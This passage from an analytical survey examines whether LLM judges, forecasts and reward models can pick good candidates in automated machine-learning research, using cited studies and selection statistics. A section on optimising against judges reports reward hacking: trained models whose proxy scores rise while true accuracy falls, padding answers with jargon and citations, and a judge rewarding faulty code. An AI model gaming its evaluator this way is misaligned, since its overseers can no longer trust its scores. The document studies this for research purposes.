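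Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) included several such rules in *MLE-World*. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on the records of 497,056 programs that AI agents wrote for 17 Kaggle tasks. From a program's code and a description of the data, the model predicts what will happen when the program runs, including any error message and the validation score (the program's score on data held back from training). They tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. The table shows how often each method came within 5% of the actual score, among the programs that produced one.

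| Method | Within 5% of the actual score |
|---|---|
| MLE-World | 78.1% |
| Copy the score of the most similar earlier program | 55.6% |
| Use the median score for the task and stage of work | 55.2% |
| Copy the score of the program it was based on | 48.8% |
| Copy a random program from the same task and stage | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a prompt only | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, with a prompt only | 16.3% |

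MLE-World clearly learned more than the typical score for each task. But a rule that ignores the code gets 55%, so most of the headline 78% can be reached without understanding the program. The two larger models that were only prompted did no better than copying a random earlier score. They were given no earlier scores, and without one it is hard to tell whether a decent result on an unfamiliar metric is 0.6 or 0.9. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their judges the current score.

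A forecast can be within 5% of each program's score without helping to rank the programs. If every competent program for a task scores between 0.95 and 0.99, a constant guess of 0.97 is always within 5% but can't rank them. Ko and colleagues tested ranking separately, at 153 points taken from earlier searches. An LLM wrote four candidate programs at each point, and the researchers ran all of them to see how well each method of choosing among them would have done.

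A program picked at random beat 10.9% of the human entries on average, counting a failed program as zero. Picking at random among the programs that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 16.4%. Picking the one with the best predicted score raised it to 17.1%, a further gain of 0.7 points with a standard error of 0.8. Picking by the programs' real validation scores gave 19.8%. MLE-World was therefore useful for spotting programs that would crash, but there was little sign that its score forecasts helped to choose among the rest. However, this was a hard test of ranking, because in 80 of the 153 cases MLE-World predicted that none of the four programs would produce a usable score.

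Familiarity with the tasks also mattered. On 300 programs from three tasks that were not in its training data, MLE-World predicted the score to within 5% 45% of the time, compared with 21% and 32% for the prompted models. Few of these programs finished with a score, so the margins of error are wide.

The forecasting test in *TasteVal* gave the judge more to go on. It covered 1,173 experiments from four machine-learning research tasks. For each one, the judge read the plan along with the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same project, then forecast the validation score. The researchers divided each error by the usual step between scores in that project:

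$$\text{scaled error} = \frac{|\text{forecast} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between successive earlier scores}}$$

They capped each value at 2 so that a few extremely bad results would not dominate the average. Using the project's last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.608, and using its best score so far gave 0.561. Because of noise, even an ideal judge would have an average error of at least 0.211.

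The researchers estimate that models have closed half the gap between the last-score rule and the noise limit, which puts their error at about 0.41. They have closed a little over 40% of the gap between the better of the two simple rules and the noise limit. The simple rules used the same project history, so the models' advantage reflects real skill. Improvement has been slow, at about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

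### Why the forecasts did better than the Genesys ratings

The contrast between a correlation of 0.70 and one of about 0.04 makes it tempting to conclude that researchers should ask for forecasts instead of grades. They may well be right to, but the two experiments differ in at least four ways:

| | Genesys ratings | Forecasts by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A grade from 0 to 5 on six criteria | The score after the change |
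| Information | Parent design, proposal with pseudo-code, related proposals and literature | Complete code, current score, proposal and code changes |
| Judge | Models from August to October 2024 | A model from 2026 |
| Candidates with outcomes | Designs that had passed review, all meant to be good | Ideas meant to improve the score and ideas meant to worsen it, in equal numbers |

The outcomes differed as well, since the Genesys benchmark scores were so noisy.

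Judges can differ greatly in accuracy even when they are asked the same question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, had 13 LLMs forecast the effects of 160 changes to the design or training of a small language model. This task is much closer to Genesys than the Kaggle tasks are. The effects were measured in bits per byte, which reflects how well the model predicts text and varies little when the same training is repeated. When the LLMs had no earlier results to consult, the rank correlations between forecast and actual gains ranged from −0.36 to 0.62, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. At least one LLM tended to rank the better changes lower, so asking for a forecast doesn't by itself produce a good judge.

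Giving the judges past results helped just as much. When Wang and colleagues gave each of the 13 LLMs the results of 320 earlier changes to the same model, every LLM's correlation rose, to between 0.64 and 0.90. The weakest judge with these records did better than the strongest without them. Increasing Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

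A simple statistical method that finds the most similar earlier changes in the records and takes their median gain had a correlation of 0.78, well above any LLM without records. This agrees with the partial success of the Genesys classifier that predicted fitness from lists of parts. For a research system with a long history in one setting, the relevant comparison is therefore between an LLM with the records and a simple method with the same records. Opus 5 with the records had a correlation of 0.90, higher than the simple method's.

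The simple method did badly when the records came from other training set-ups. Across five set-ups, its average correlation was 0.36, against 0.63 for Opus 5 with no records and 0.73 with them. In one case, based on records from other set-ups, a variant of the training algorithm Muon looked likely to improve the result by 0.018 bits per byte. But the set-up being tested already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Opus 5, which had read the description of the set-up, forecast that the result would get worse by 0.035.

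The mix of candidates in Bansal and colleagues' study probably made the forecasts look more accurate. They asked for harmful ideas to test whether judges could recognise losses as well as gains, and told the proposing models to make these ideas look like sensible suggestions. Including them widens the spread of outcomes, which raises the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If the intended improvements alone had 70% of the full spread, the range-restriction formula would reduce the $R^2$ of Opus 5.5 from 0.49 to about 0.32. The 70% is a guess, because Bansal and colleagues don't report the spread or the $R^2$ for the two halves separately.

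Mixing ideas meant to improve the score with ideas meant to lower it could have made direction easier to predict. Ideas meant to improve the score did so 88% of the time when Fable 5.1 proposed them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Among the ideas meant to lower it, 15%, 15% and 27% improved it instead. Guessing the direction from the proposer's instruction alone would therefore have been right about 74% of the time. As judges, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse than that, and GPT-6 Astra did only slightly better. The judges didn't see the instruction, but a judge that could tell which ideas the proposer expected to fail would have done well. That ability would help much less in an ordinary search, where every idea is meant to improve the score. A judge would still have something to predict, however, since nearly half of Kimi K3's intended improvements didn't work.

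There is less evidence on whether asking for a forecast helps. It should, because a forecast leaves out qualities such as originality that may count against performance, and makes the judge consider whether the idea will work, which Si and colleagues' human reviewers often took for granted. But asking for a forecast can't give a judge knowledge it lacks. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. However, the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were.

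To separate the four explanations, a researcher would have to vary one factor at a time on the same candidates. The 269 ideas from Bansal and colleagues would work, because the data is already released and no training would have to be repeated. One model from 2024 and one from 2026 would each give every idea both a Genesys-style grade and a forecast, once from the description alone and once with the code and current score. The researcher would then compute the rank correlation between each of the eight resulting sets of judgments and the actual changes, first for all the ideas and then for the intended improvements only.

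If the 2026 model's grades predicted the results nearly as well as its forecasts did, the wording of the question would matter little, and the weak Genesys correlation would be due more to old models, missing information or the narrow range of designs. If the correlation between its grades and the results stayed near zero while its forecasts did well, the rubric would explain the weak correlation. With about 135 intended improvements, each correlation would have a margin of error of up to 0.17, which is small enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Genesys and Opus 5.5 but perhaps not a modest benefit from asking for a forecast.

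## From correlation to choosing candidates

For a research system, the value of a correlation between judge scores and outcomes depends on how much better candidates chosen by score turn out than candidates picked at random.

### What the top score gains

Measure scores and outcomes in standard deviations from their means, and suppose that outcomes rise with scores in a straight line. A candidate with score $x$ then has an expected outcome of

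$$E[y \mid x] = r\,x$$

If a system generates $N$ candidates and builds the one with the highest score, its expected gain over a random pick is

$$\text{gain} = r\,e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the average height of the top score among $N$. If outcomes have the same bell-shaped distribution as scores, $e_N$ is also what the system would gain by always finding the true best. Picking by score therefore gains a fraction $r$ of the possible improvement. Bansal and colleagues give the same result as $\sqrt{R^2}$. By their calculation, the top pick of Claude Opus 5.5 gains about 70% of what the best idea would, and the top pick of Kimi K3 about 36%.

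The best of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The candidate a judge scores highest is on average 0.15 standard deviations above the mean if the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, and 1.08 if the correlation is 0.7. In Genesys, where fitness had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the best of ten approved designs would be about 6 points above average. The reviewer's favourite, at a correlation of 0.04, would be about a quarter of a point above average, or the same amount below if the true correlation is negative.

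Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for a better judge, because $e_N$ grows slowly, from 1.16 for five candidates to 2.51 for 100. Choosing among five candidates with a judge whose correlation is 0.7 gives a gain of 0.81, slightly more than the 0.75 from choosing among 100 with a judge whose correlation is 0.3.

Most systems can afford to build more than one candidate. Suppose that a system builds the three with the highest scores out of ten, measures them and keeps the best. The gains, again in standard deviations, are roughly:

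| Correlation | Build the top one | Build the top three, keep the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Building three candidates at random and keeping the one that measures best gains more than building only the candidate scored highest by a judge with a correlation of 0.5. With a weak judge, nearly all the gain in the last column comes from the measurements. A system that builds several candidates and keeps the best can therefore improve steadily even if its judge is useless, so its improvement doesn't show that the judge works.

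The last column assumes exact measurements. If the benchmark's reliability is only 0.5, which is the rough guess for Genesys, keeping the best of three random designs gains 0.60 instead of 0.85.

### The correlation among the candidates on offer

The $r$ in the formula must be the correlation among the candidates the system is choosing between. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how different this correlation can be from the one across a whole dataset.

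Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from versions of the Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data, which are themselves only a stand-in for quality. Across all the answers the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. Landesberg then picked the highest-scored answer to each prompt and calculated how much of the possible gain this recovered:

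$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{chosen} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}$$

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The reason is that most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts got good answers from every model and others got bad ones, and GPT-5 could tell which were which. If $b_x$ and $b_y$ are the shares of the variation in judge scores and reference scores that lie between prompts, the overall correlation is

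$$r = \sqrt{b_x b_y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_x)(1-b_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

Here $b_x$ was 0.74, $b_y$ was 0.81, and the correlation within prompts was 0.27. The second term is therefore $0.22 \times 0.27$, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the headline correlation came from differences between prompts in average score and outcome, which don't help in choosing among the answers to one prompt.

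Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the selection formula predicts, and well below the overall correlation. But on another set of prompts, where usually only one of the four answers is right, recovery was much higher than the within-prompt correlation (87% versus 0.63) because right-or-wrong outcomes aren't bell-shaped.

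For a research system, the equivalent of a prompt is a research problem or a parent design. A judge's scores can correlate strongly with outcomes across a mixed collection of proposals because they reflect which benchmarks are hard or which parents are weak. The same judge may still be unable to choose among four proposals for the same parent. The forecasts that Bansal and colleagues collected are less exposed to this problem because they were compared with changes in score.

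Ties made GPT-5's choices worse. It used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, so the choice between them was random. Rescaling the scores can't separate ties. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the figures for both methods. But the direct comparison was usually right even where the separate scores had tied and the references differed.

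However, direct comparison did worse than ordinary scores in a smaller test where the judge compared all four answers with one another. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, while the comparisons used at least twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 80% with ordinary scores is far above the 21% in the main experiment. Recovery evidently depends heavily on the set-up, so a figure from one pool of candidates is a poor guide to recovery in another.

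### Ranking systems is easier than ranking candidates

Some of the most encouraging correlations are between averages for whole systems. In *D2K-BENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the main calculations in machine learning. Five models wrote kernels for 26 tasks, once with guidance on an expert's design and once without. In a separate run, each model wrote a design for each task but no code.

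The judge, Qwen3.8-Max, graded the designs and the code from 0 to 100 against criteria based on expert designs, without access to running times. The speeds below are relative to an early correct kernel by another model, Fable 5, and higher is faster. The code scores and speeds come from the runs without guidance.

| Model | Design score | Code score | Speed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73 | 68 | 2.68 | 26 |
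| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 63 | 1.38 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 62 | 1.31 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 45 | 1.18 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 49 | 1.16 | 22 |

The squared differences between the ranks for design and speed add up to 4, so the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

With five models, this is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, eight match the speeds at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 7% of the time. On a two-sided test, only a perfect order would be statistically significant. The scores are also a poor guide to the size of the differences in speed. GPT-5.6 Sol's designs scored one point below GPT-6 Astra's, but Astra's kernels were twice as fast.

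Some of the agreement comes from how failures are scored. A kernel that fails the correctness checks gets a code score of 0, regardless of the judge's rating, and a speed of 0.5. GLM-5.3 failed on five tasks and Kimi K3 on four, which lowered both their code scores and their speeds. Without those fixed values, GLM-5.3 averages a speed of about 1.45 on the tasks it solved and Kimi K3 about 1.35, which puts GLM-5.3 ahead of every model except Astra. The rank correlation with speed then falls from 0.9 to 0.3 for code scores, and from 0.8 to 0.1 for design scores. This comparison is rough, because the two models may have failed on the harder tasks. Correctness is also an outcome worth predicting. But the table gives little evidence that the judge's scores predict which of two working kernels is faster.

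The design scores are even less like a test of a research system's reviewer. Each model wrote its designs in a separate run, so the judge may not have graded the design that the model built. Li and colleagues call the match between scores and speed approximate and say they have shown it only for averages across models.

Averaging can produce a high correlation from almost nothing. Take an invented judge that recognises which systems are better overall but can't rank the candidates from any one system. Suppose that 5% of the variation in both scores and outcomes lies between systems, and that the systems' true averages on the two correlate at 0.9. Across individual candidates the correlation is $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$, about the size of the Genesys figure. Averaging 100 candidates from each system removes nearly all the other variation, and the correlation between the averages becomes

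$$\frac{0.045}{0.05 + 0.95/100} \approx 0.76$$

This judge would be useful for choosing which model should write the proposals and useless for choosing among that model's proposals.

Some judges also agree only weakly with human votes on individual comparisons but rank systems much as the votes do when their judgments are averaged. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. They measured agreement on individual comparisons with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30, yet their rankings of the nine systems had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking from human votes. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a rank correlation of only 0.22.

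More verdicts would probably not make Luna reliable. Human votes gave a clear winner for 23 pairs of systems. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku reliably picked the same winner in 22 of them. In 16 of the pairs, Luna did not reliably pick the same winner at any sample size Han and Kim tried. Averaging over more verdicts cancels random errors, but it does not correct a judge's consistent preference for the wrong system.

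*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that including systems of widely varying quality can also raise the correlation. Anyone choosing between two strong models therefore needs to know how well the judge distinguishes between those two.

### Accurate judges and useful judges

A developer might instead pick the judge that does best on a benchmark for judges. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this works for reward models, which are language models trained to rate an answer's quality with a single number. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones.

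They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model, on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. This is good evidence that the benchmark identifies reward models that choose well. But it is again a correlation between systems, here the judges, and doesn't mean that any one judge's scores correlate at 0.87 with the quality of individual answers.

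Accuracy was a much worse guide when Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models for training. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly adjusts a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. These four reward models illustrate the results:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
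|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the language model, most accurate | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same lineage, moderately accurate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same lineage, less accurate | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Different lineage, most accurate | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The most accurate of the 17 reward models chose the best answers but was almost useless for training. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model having started from a different fine-tuned model than the one being trained. Nine reward models with the same lineage had accuracies from 49.8 to 68.7, but the results after training were all between 59.5 and 60.7, with no sign that higher accuracy helped. Very poor reward models did make the results worse, so the benchmark was still useful for ruling them out.

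The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

Choosing among 16 answers doesn't change the language model, but training changes the answers it produces, and a reward model that was accurate on the old answers may be wrong about the new ones. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so their figures exclude any damage from training too long.

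### When candidates adapt to the judge

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. It applies to a research system whenever the proposer rewrites a proposal to satisfy a review, or the system generates new candidates from high-scoring ones.

As long as the straight-line relationship holds and $r$ is positive, choosing from a larger pool always raises the expected outcome, so noise in the scores isn't enough to make outcomes worse. The expected outcome rises by less than the score does, and this shortfall is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. With a correlation of 0.3, the top-scored of 1,000 candidates is 3.24 standard deviations above average in score and 0.97 above average in outcome.

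For outcomes to fall, the relationship has to be different at scores that were rare when someone measured the correlation. Suppose that the expected outcome follows the curve $0.3x - 0.1x^2$, which rises until a score of 1.5 and then turns down. Only about 7% of ordinary candidates have scores beyond that point, and the correlation across the whole pool is still 0.3. The expected gains over a random pick are then:

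| Candidates to choose from | Gain if the relationship is a straight line | Gain if it is the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

A standard validity check would give both judges the same correlation, yet with the second one a larger pool makes the chosen candidate worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known early measurement of this effect. Because human ratings are expensive, they let one large reward model stand in for the truth, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then chose the answer with the highest imitation score out of $n$, or trained a language model on that score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell. For choosing the best of $n$, they fitted

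$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $R$ is the improvement in the true score and $d$ measures how far the choice moves answers away from the model's usual ones. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. Ten answers give a $d$ of about 1.2, 1,000 give 2.4, and 60,000, the most they tried, give 3.2. Larger imitators had a smaller $\beta$, so more selection was possible before the decline set in. Gao and colleagues put the decline down mainly to answers unlike those the imitators had learned from. A reward model that has only seen longer answers do better, for example, may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

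More recent work has found the same rise and fall with LLM judges. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with GPT-4o-mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

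A constant upward bias in the judge's scores couldn't produce this pattern, because it would raise one curve without bending the other. The stronger judge is still an LLM, so its scores aren't measured outcomes. Leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step helped, but the science scores still fell by 16 to 18 points.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) compares a proxy reward with answer accuracy as a model is trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward stayed close to zero during training.

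Selection without training can have a similar result. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight Python programs in each of 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from tests available during the search and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Gozel measured the real outcome with hidden tests.

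On a task about merging overlapping intervals, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. As judge, Opus 4.8 described what the line responsible did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When Gozel had the models solve the task themselves, Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of three attempts and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three. With Haiku as judge, only four of 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

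The gap between score and correctness existed from the first round, so selection may have preserved the mistake more than it created it. The result for a research system is much the same either way. Two of Gozel's four tasks showed no gap, because Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the start.

Optimising against an imperfect judge is dangerous when candidates can exploit the judge's errors. If a judge overrates confident wording, for example, selection and rewriting will favour candidates that have more of it. Uniform leniency, the example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), does no such harm because it doesn't change which candidate wins.

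In Genesys, the proposer redrafts rejected proposals for the same reviewer, so the rating of a first draft might predict fitness better than the rating of a fifth. Cheng and colleagues could check this by grouping proposals by number of drafts and computing the correlation between rating and fitness in each group.

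## The reviewer as a filter for novelty

Cheng and colleagues defend the Genesys reviewer as a filter for novelty, despite the near-zero correlation between its ratings and fitness. Because fitness doesn't measure novelty, a search that followed fitness alone could keep testing minor variants of designs that already work. A reviewer that rejected copies and badly thought-out proposals would prevent this, but its success wouldn't show up in a correlation computed only on the designs it accepted. The rejected proposals might also have had lower fitness than the accepted ones.

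This defence is reasonable, since a filter is useful because of what it removes. But it depends on the reviewer removing the right proposals, and the Genesys experiment provides almost no evidence on whether it does.

### How Genesys looks for copies

Genesys keeps its past proposals in a library. Like HindSight, it turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists. When a new proposal arrives, Genesys measures its cosine distance from the earlier ones:

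$$\text{distance}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two lists, and the fraction is their cosine similarity. Genesys shows the reviewer the four nearest proposals that are at most 0.5 away. It also shows up to two siblings, which it picks at random from the earlier proposals with exactly the same parents.

The search does not reject any proposals by itself. The reviewer reads these proposals, but gives each one a single rating that covers copying along with everything else in the rubric. The prompt's instruction to give copies a low rating applies only to copies of siblings.

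The random choice of siblings is a weak safeguard, because a few successful parents in Genesys had many descendants. If a parent already has 40 offspring and a new proposal repeats one of them, two random siblings will include the original only 5% of the time. Otherwise, the search for the nearest four has to find it. It probably will if the wording is similar, but it may not if the proposer described the same change in different terms.

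Genesys has other defences against copying. The proposer sees some sibling designs and has instructions not to repeat them, and the observer compares the code of new units with earlier code. Even if few copies reached training, the reviewer might not be the reason. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a rating as low as 3.0, so either it reviewed hardly any copies or it didn't mark them down very far.

### What would test the defence

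A researcher could test whether the reviewer catches copies by rewording some earlier proposals and submitting them as new. The test should also include original proposals, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every copy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are copies, and the reviewer catches 90% of the copies but mistakes 10% of the original proposals for copies. It would then reject 45 copies and 95 original proposals, so even a fairly accurate filter can reject more original proposals than copies when copies are rare.

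A first check would take little work because Cheng and colleagues released the designs and the conversations between the LLMs. Anyone could count how often a review gave copying as a reason for a low rating, and read the most similar pairs among the 1,062 tested designs to look for copies that passed.

Building some of the rejected proposals would also test the claim that they would have done worse. The experiment's coding stage cost an average of $22.54 per design in language-model fees, so coding 100 rejected proposals would cost about $2,250. Training them at the smallest size would take one eight-GPU machine about 12 hours, by Cheng and colleagues' middle estimate. If their fitness varied as much as that of the approved designs, the difference in average fitness between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points.

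The same 100 designs would show how often the reviewer rejects good ideas. If its verdicts were unrelated to fitness, about ten of the 100 should score as well as the best tenth of the approved designs. Experts who didn't know the verdicts would also have to judge how original the proposals are, because if the defence is right, an original idea can be worth keeping even if its fitness is low.

However, the reviewer may have permanently excluded few ideas. Genesys sends rejected drafts back for revision, and only 6.3% of design sessions failed before training. That figure presumably includes proposals that never passed review and code that never worked. Even if the reviewer had blocked all of these designs, and they would have scored 8 points (two standard deviations) below average, including them would have lowered average fitness by only about half a point. If the reviewer improved the designs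 much, it must have been mainly through its advice. Building some rejected first drafts alongside their approved revisions would show whether the advice helped.

None of the reduced versions of Genesys left out the reviewer. The closest was a version without literature search, in which average fitness rose by 3.4 points over the first 300 designs, compared with 4.1 in the full system. Removing the search presumably weakened the reviewer's check for novelty, but it also took the literature away from the proposer. The comparison measured fitness, not whether the designs became less original.

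### When original designs score lower

Cheng and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's safer proposals gained fitness but lost novelty. They argue that in scientific discovery it can be worth accepting lower fitness to explore more inspiring designs, and they recommend a mix of models as proposers. The evidence for the trade-off is mostly an impression from reading proposals. Designs from o1-mini's proposals were also slightly fitter, though Cheng and colleagues don't describe those as conservative. They also recommend that people check the quality of proposals before relying on such a system in practice, which suggests limited confidence in the reviewer as a filter for quality.

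If the trade-off is real, even a small difference in fitness could give a reviewer that rewards novelty a negative correlation while it does what its instructions ask. Suppose that half the approved proposals are conservative and half are original. The reviewer recognises which is which and rates the original ones 0.2 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each half. The original designs average 0.6 percentage points lower in fitness, and within each half the rating has nothing to do with fitness. The covariance between rating and fitness is then the product of half of each difference, and the correlation is

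$$\frac{0.1 \times (-0.003)}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.1^2} \times 0.04} \approx -0.04$$

which is one of the two possible values of the Genesys correlation.

But a reviewer that couldn't recognise originality could easily get the same result, for example by favouring fashionable terms that happen to go with slightly worse designs. The correlation with fitness therefore can't support or refute the novelty defence, and the negative correlation between novelty ratings and HindSight scores is similarly ambiguous. To test the defence, a researcher would need to compare the ratings with a separate measure of originality, such as expert judgments.

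The example also shows a problem with using one rating both to reject copies and to judge quality. A filter only has to establish that a proposal isn't a copy. In Genesys, the top grade is for "highly innovative" designs, so originality keeps raising the rating even after copying has been ruled out. A separate yes-or-no check for copying could reject copies without favouring the most unusual designs among the rest.

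### How well LLMs judge novelty

The defence also assumes that an LLM can tell whether an idea is new. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested this with RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose ICLR reviewers roughly agreed on novelty, and converted the reviewers' average novelty ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven LLMs then scored the novelty of 277 of the ideas. For each idea, they read a summary and the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average.

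The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. None correctly identified any of the 15 ideas with a human score of 1, which a novelty filter most needs to catch. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same tendency toward middle scores in a second group of models that included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

Both teams measured accuracy with macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five possible scores with equal weight. The table compares the best model from each team with three simple rules, whose results can be calculated from how often humans gave each score.

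| Method | Macro-F1 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Guess at random, using all scores equally | 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Guess at random, using each score as often as the humans did | 20.0 | 1.20 |
| Always answer 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |

On macro-F1, the best models did slightly worse than random guessing. Their average errors look low, but always answering 3 does about as well. Macro-F1 is harsh because it counts only exact matches. A judge that gave weak ideas a 3 and strong ideas a 4 would get a low macro-F1 but could still be useful for ranking, though much less so as a filter with a fixed pass mark.

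The models' explanations were better than their scores. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the aspects that the human justifications listed as already known, and about 86% of those listed as new. It also gave many arguments that the humans hadn't, so some of this overlap comes from its longer lists. Still, Schopf and colleagues suspected that the models had made better judgments than their scores reflected.

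Their method, Think-Probe-Respond, is designed to recover those judgments. The model first reasons about an idea in words, without scoring it. A simple classifier then predicts the human score from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at the last step of its reasoning. Finally, the model writes its justification given that prediction. The researchers trained the classifier on the benchmark's 1,104 training ideas and left the language model unchanged.

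The method beat the best alternative for each model by an average of 22.3%, but that is a relative gain on very low scores. Across nine models, macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2, compared with 20.0 for guessing in proportion to the human scores. A classifier that read the hidden state at the start of the reasoning averaged about 20, and reading it at the end raised this to about 22. The method makes the scores less bunched, but there is little sign that the hidden states contain an expert judgment to extract. It also requires access to a model's internal states, which outside users of models such as GPT-4o and Claude don't have.

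*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) examines research questions instead of complete ideas. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that LLMs reconstructed from 746 published computer-science papers. Other models read some of the work those papers built on and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts compared the paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which, and chose the less obvious one.

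| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

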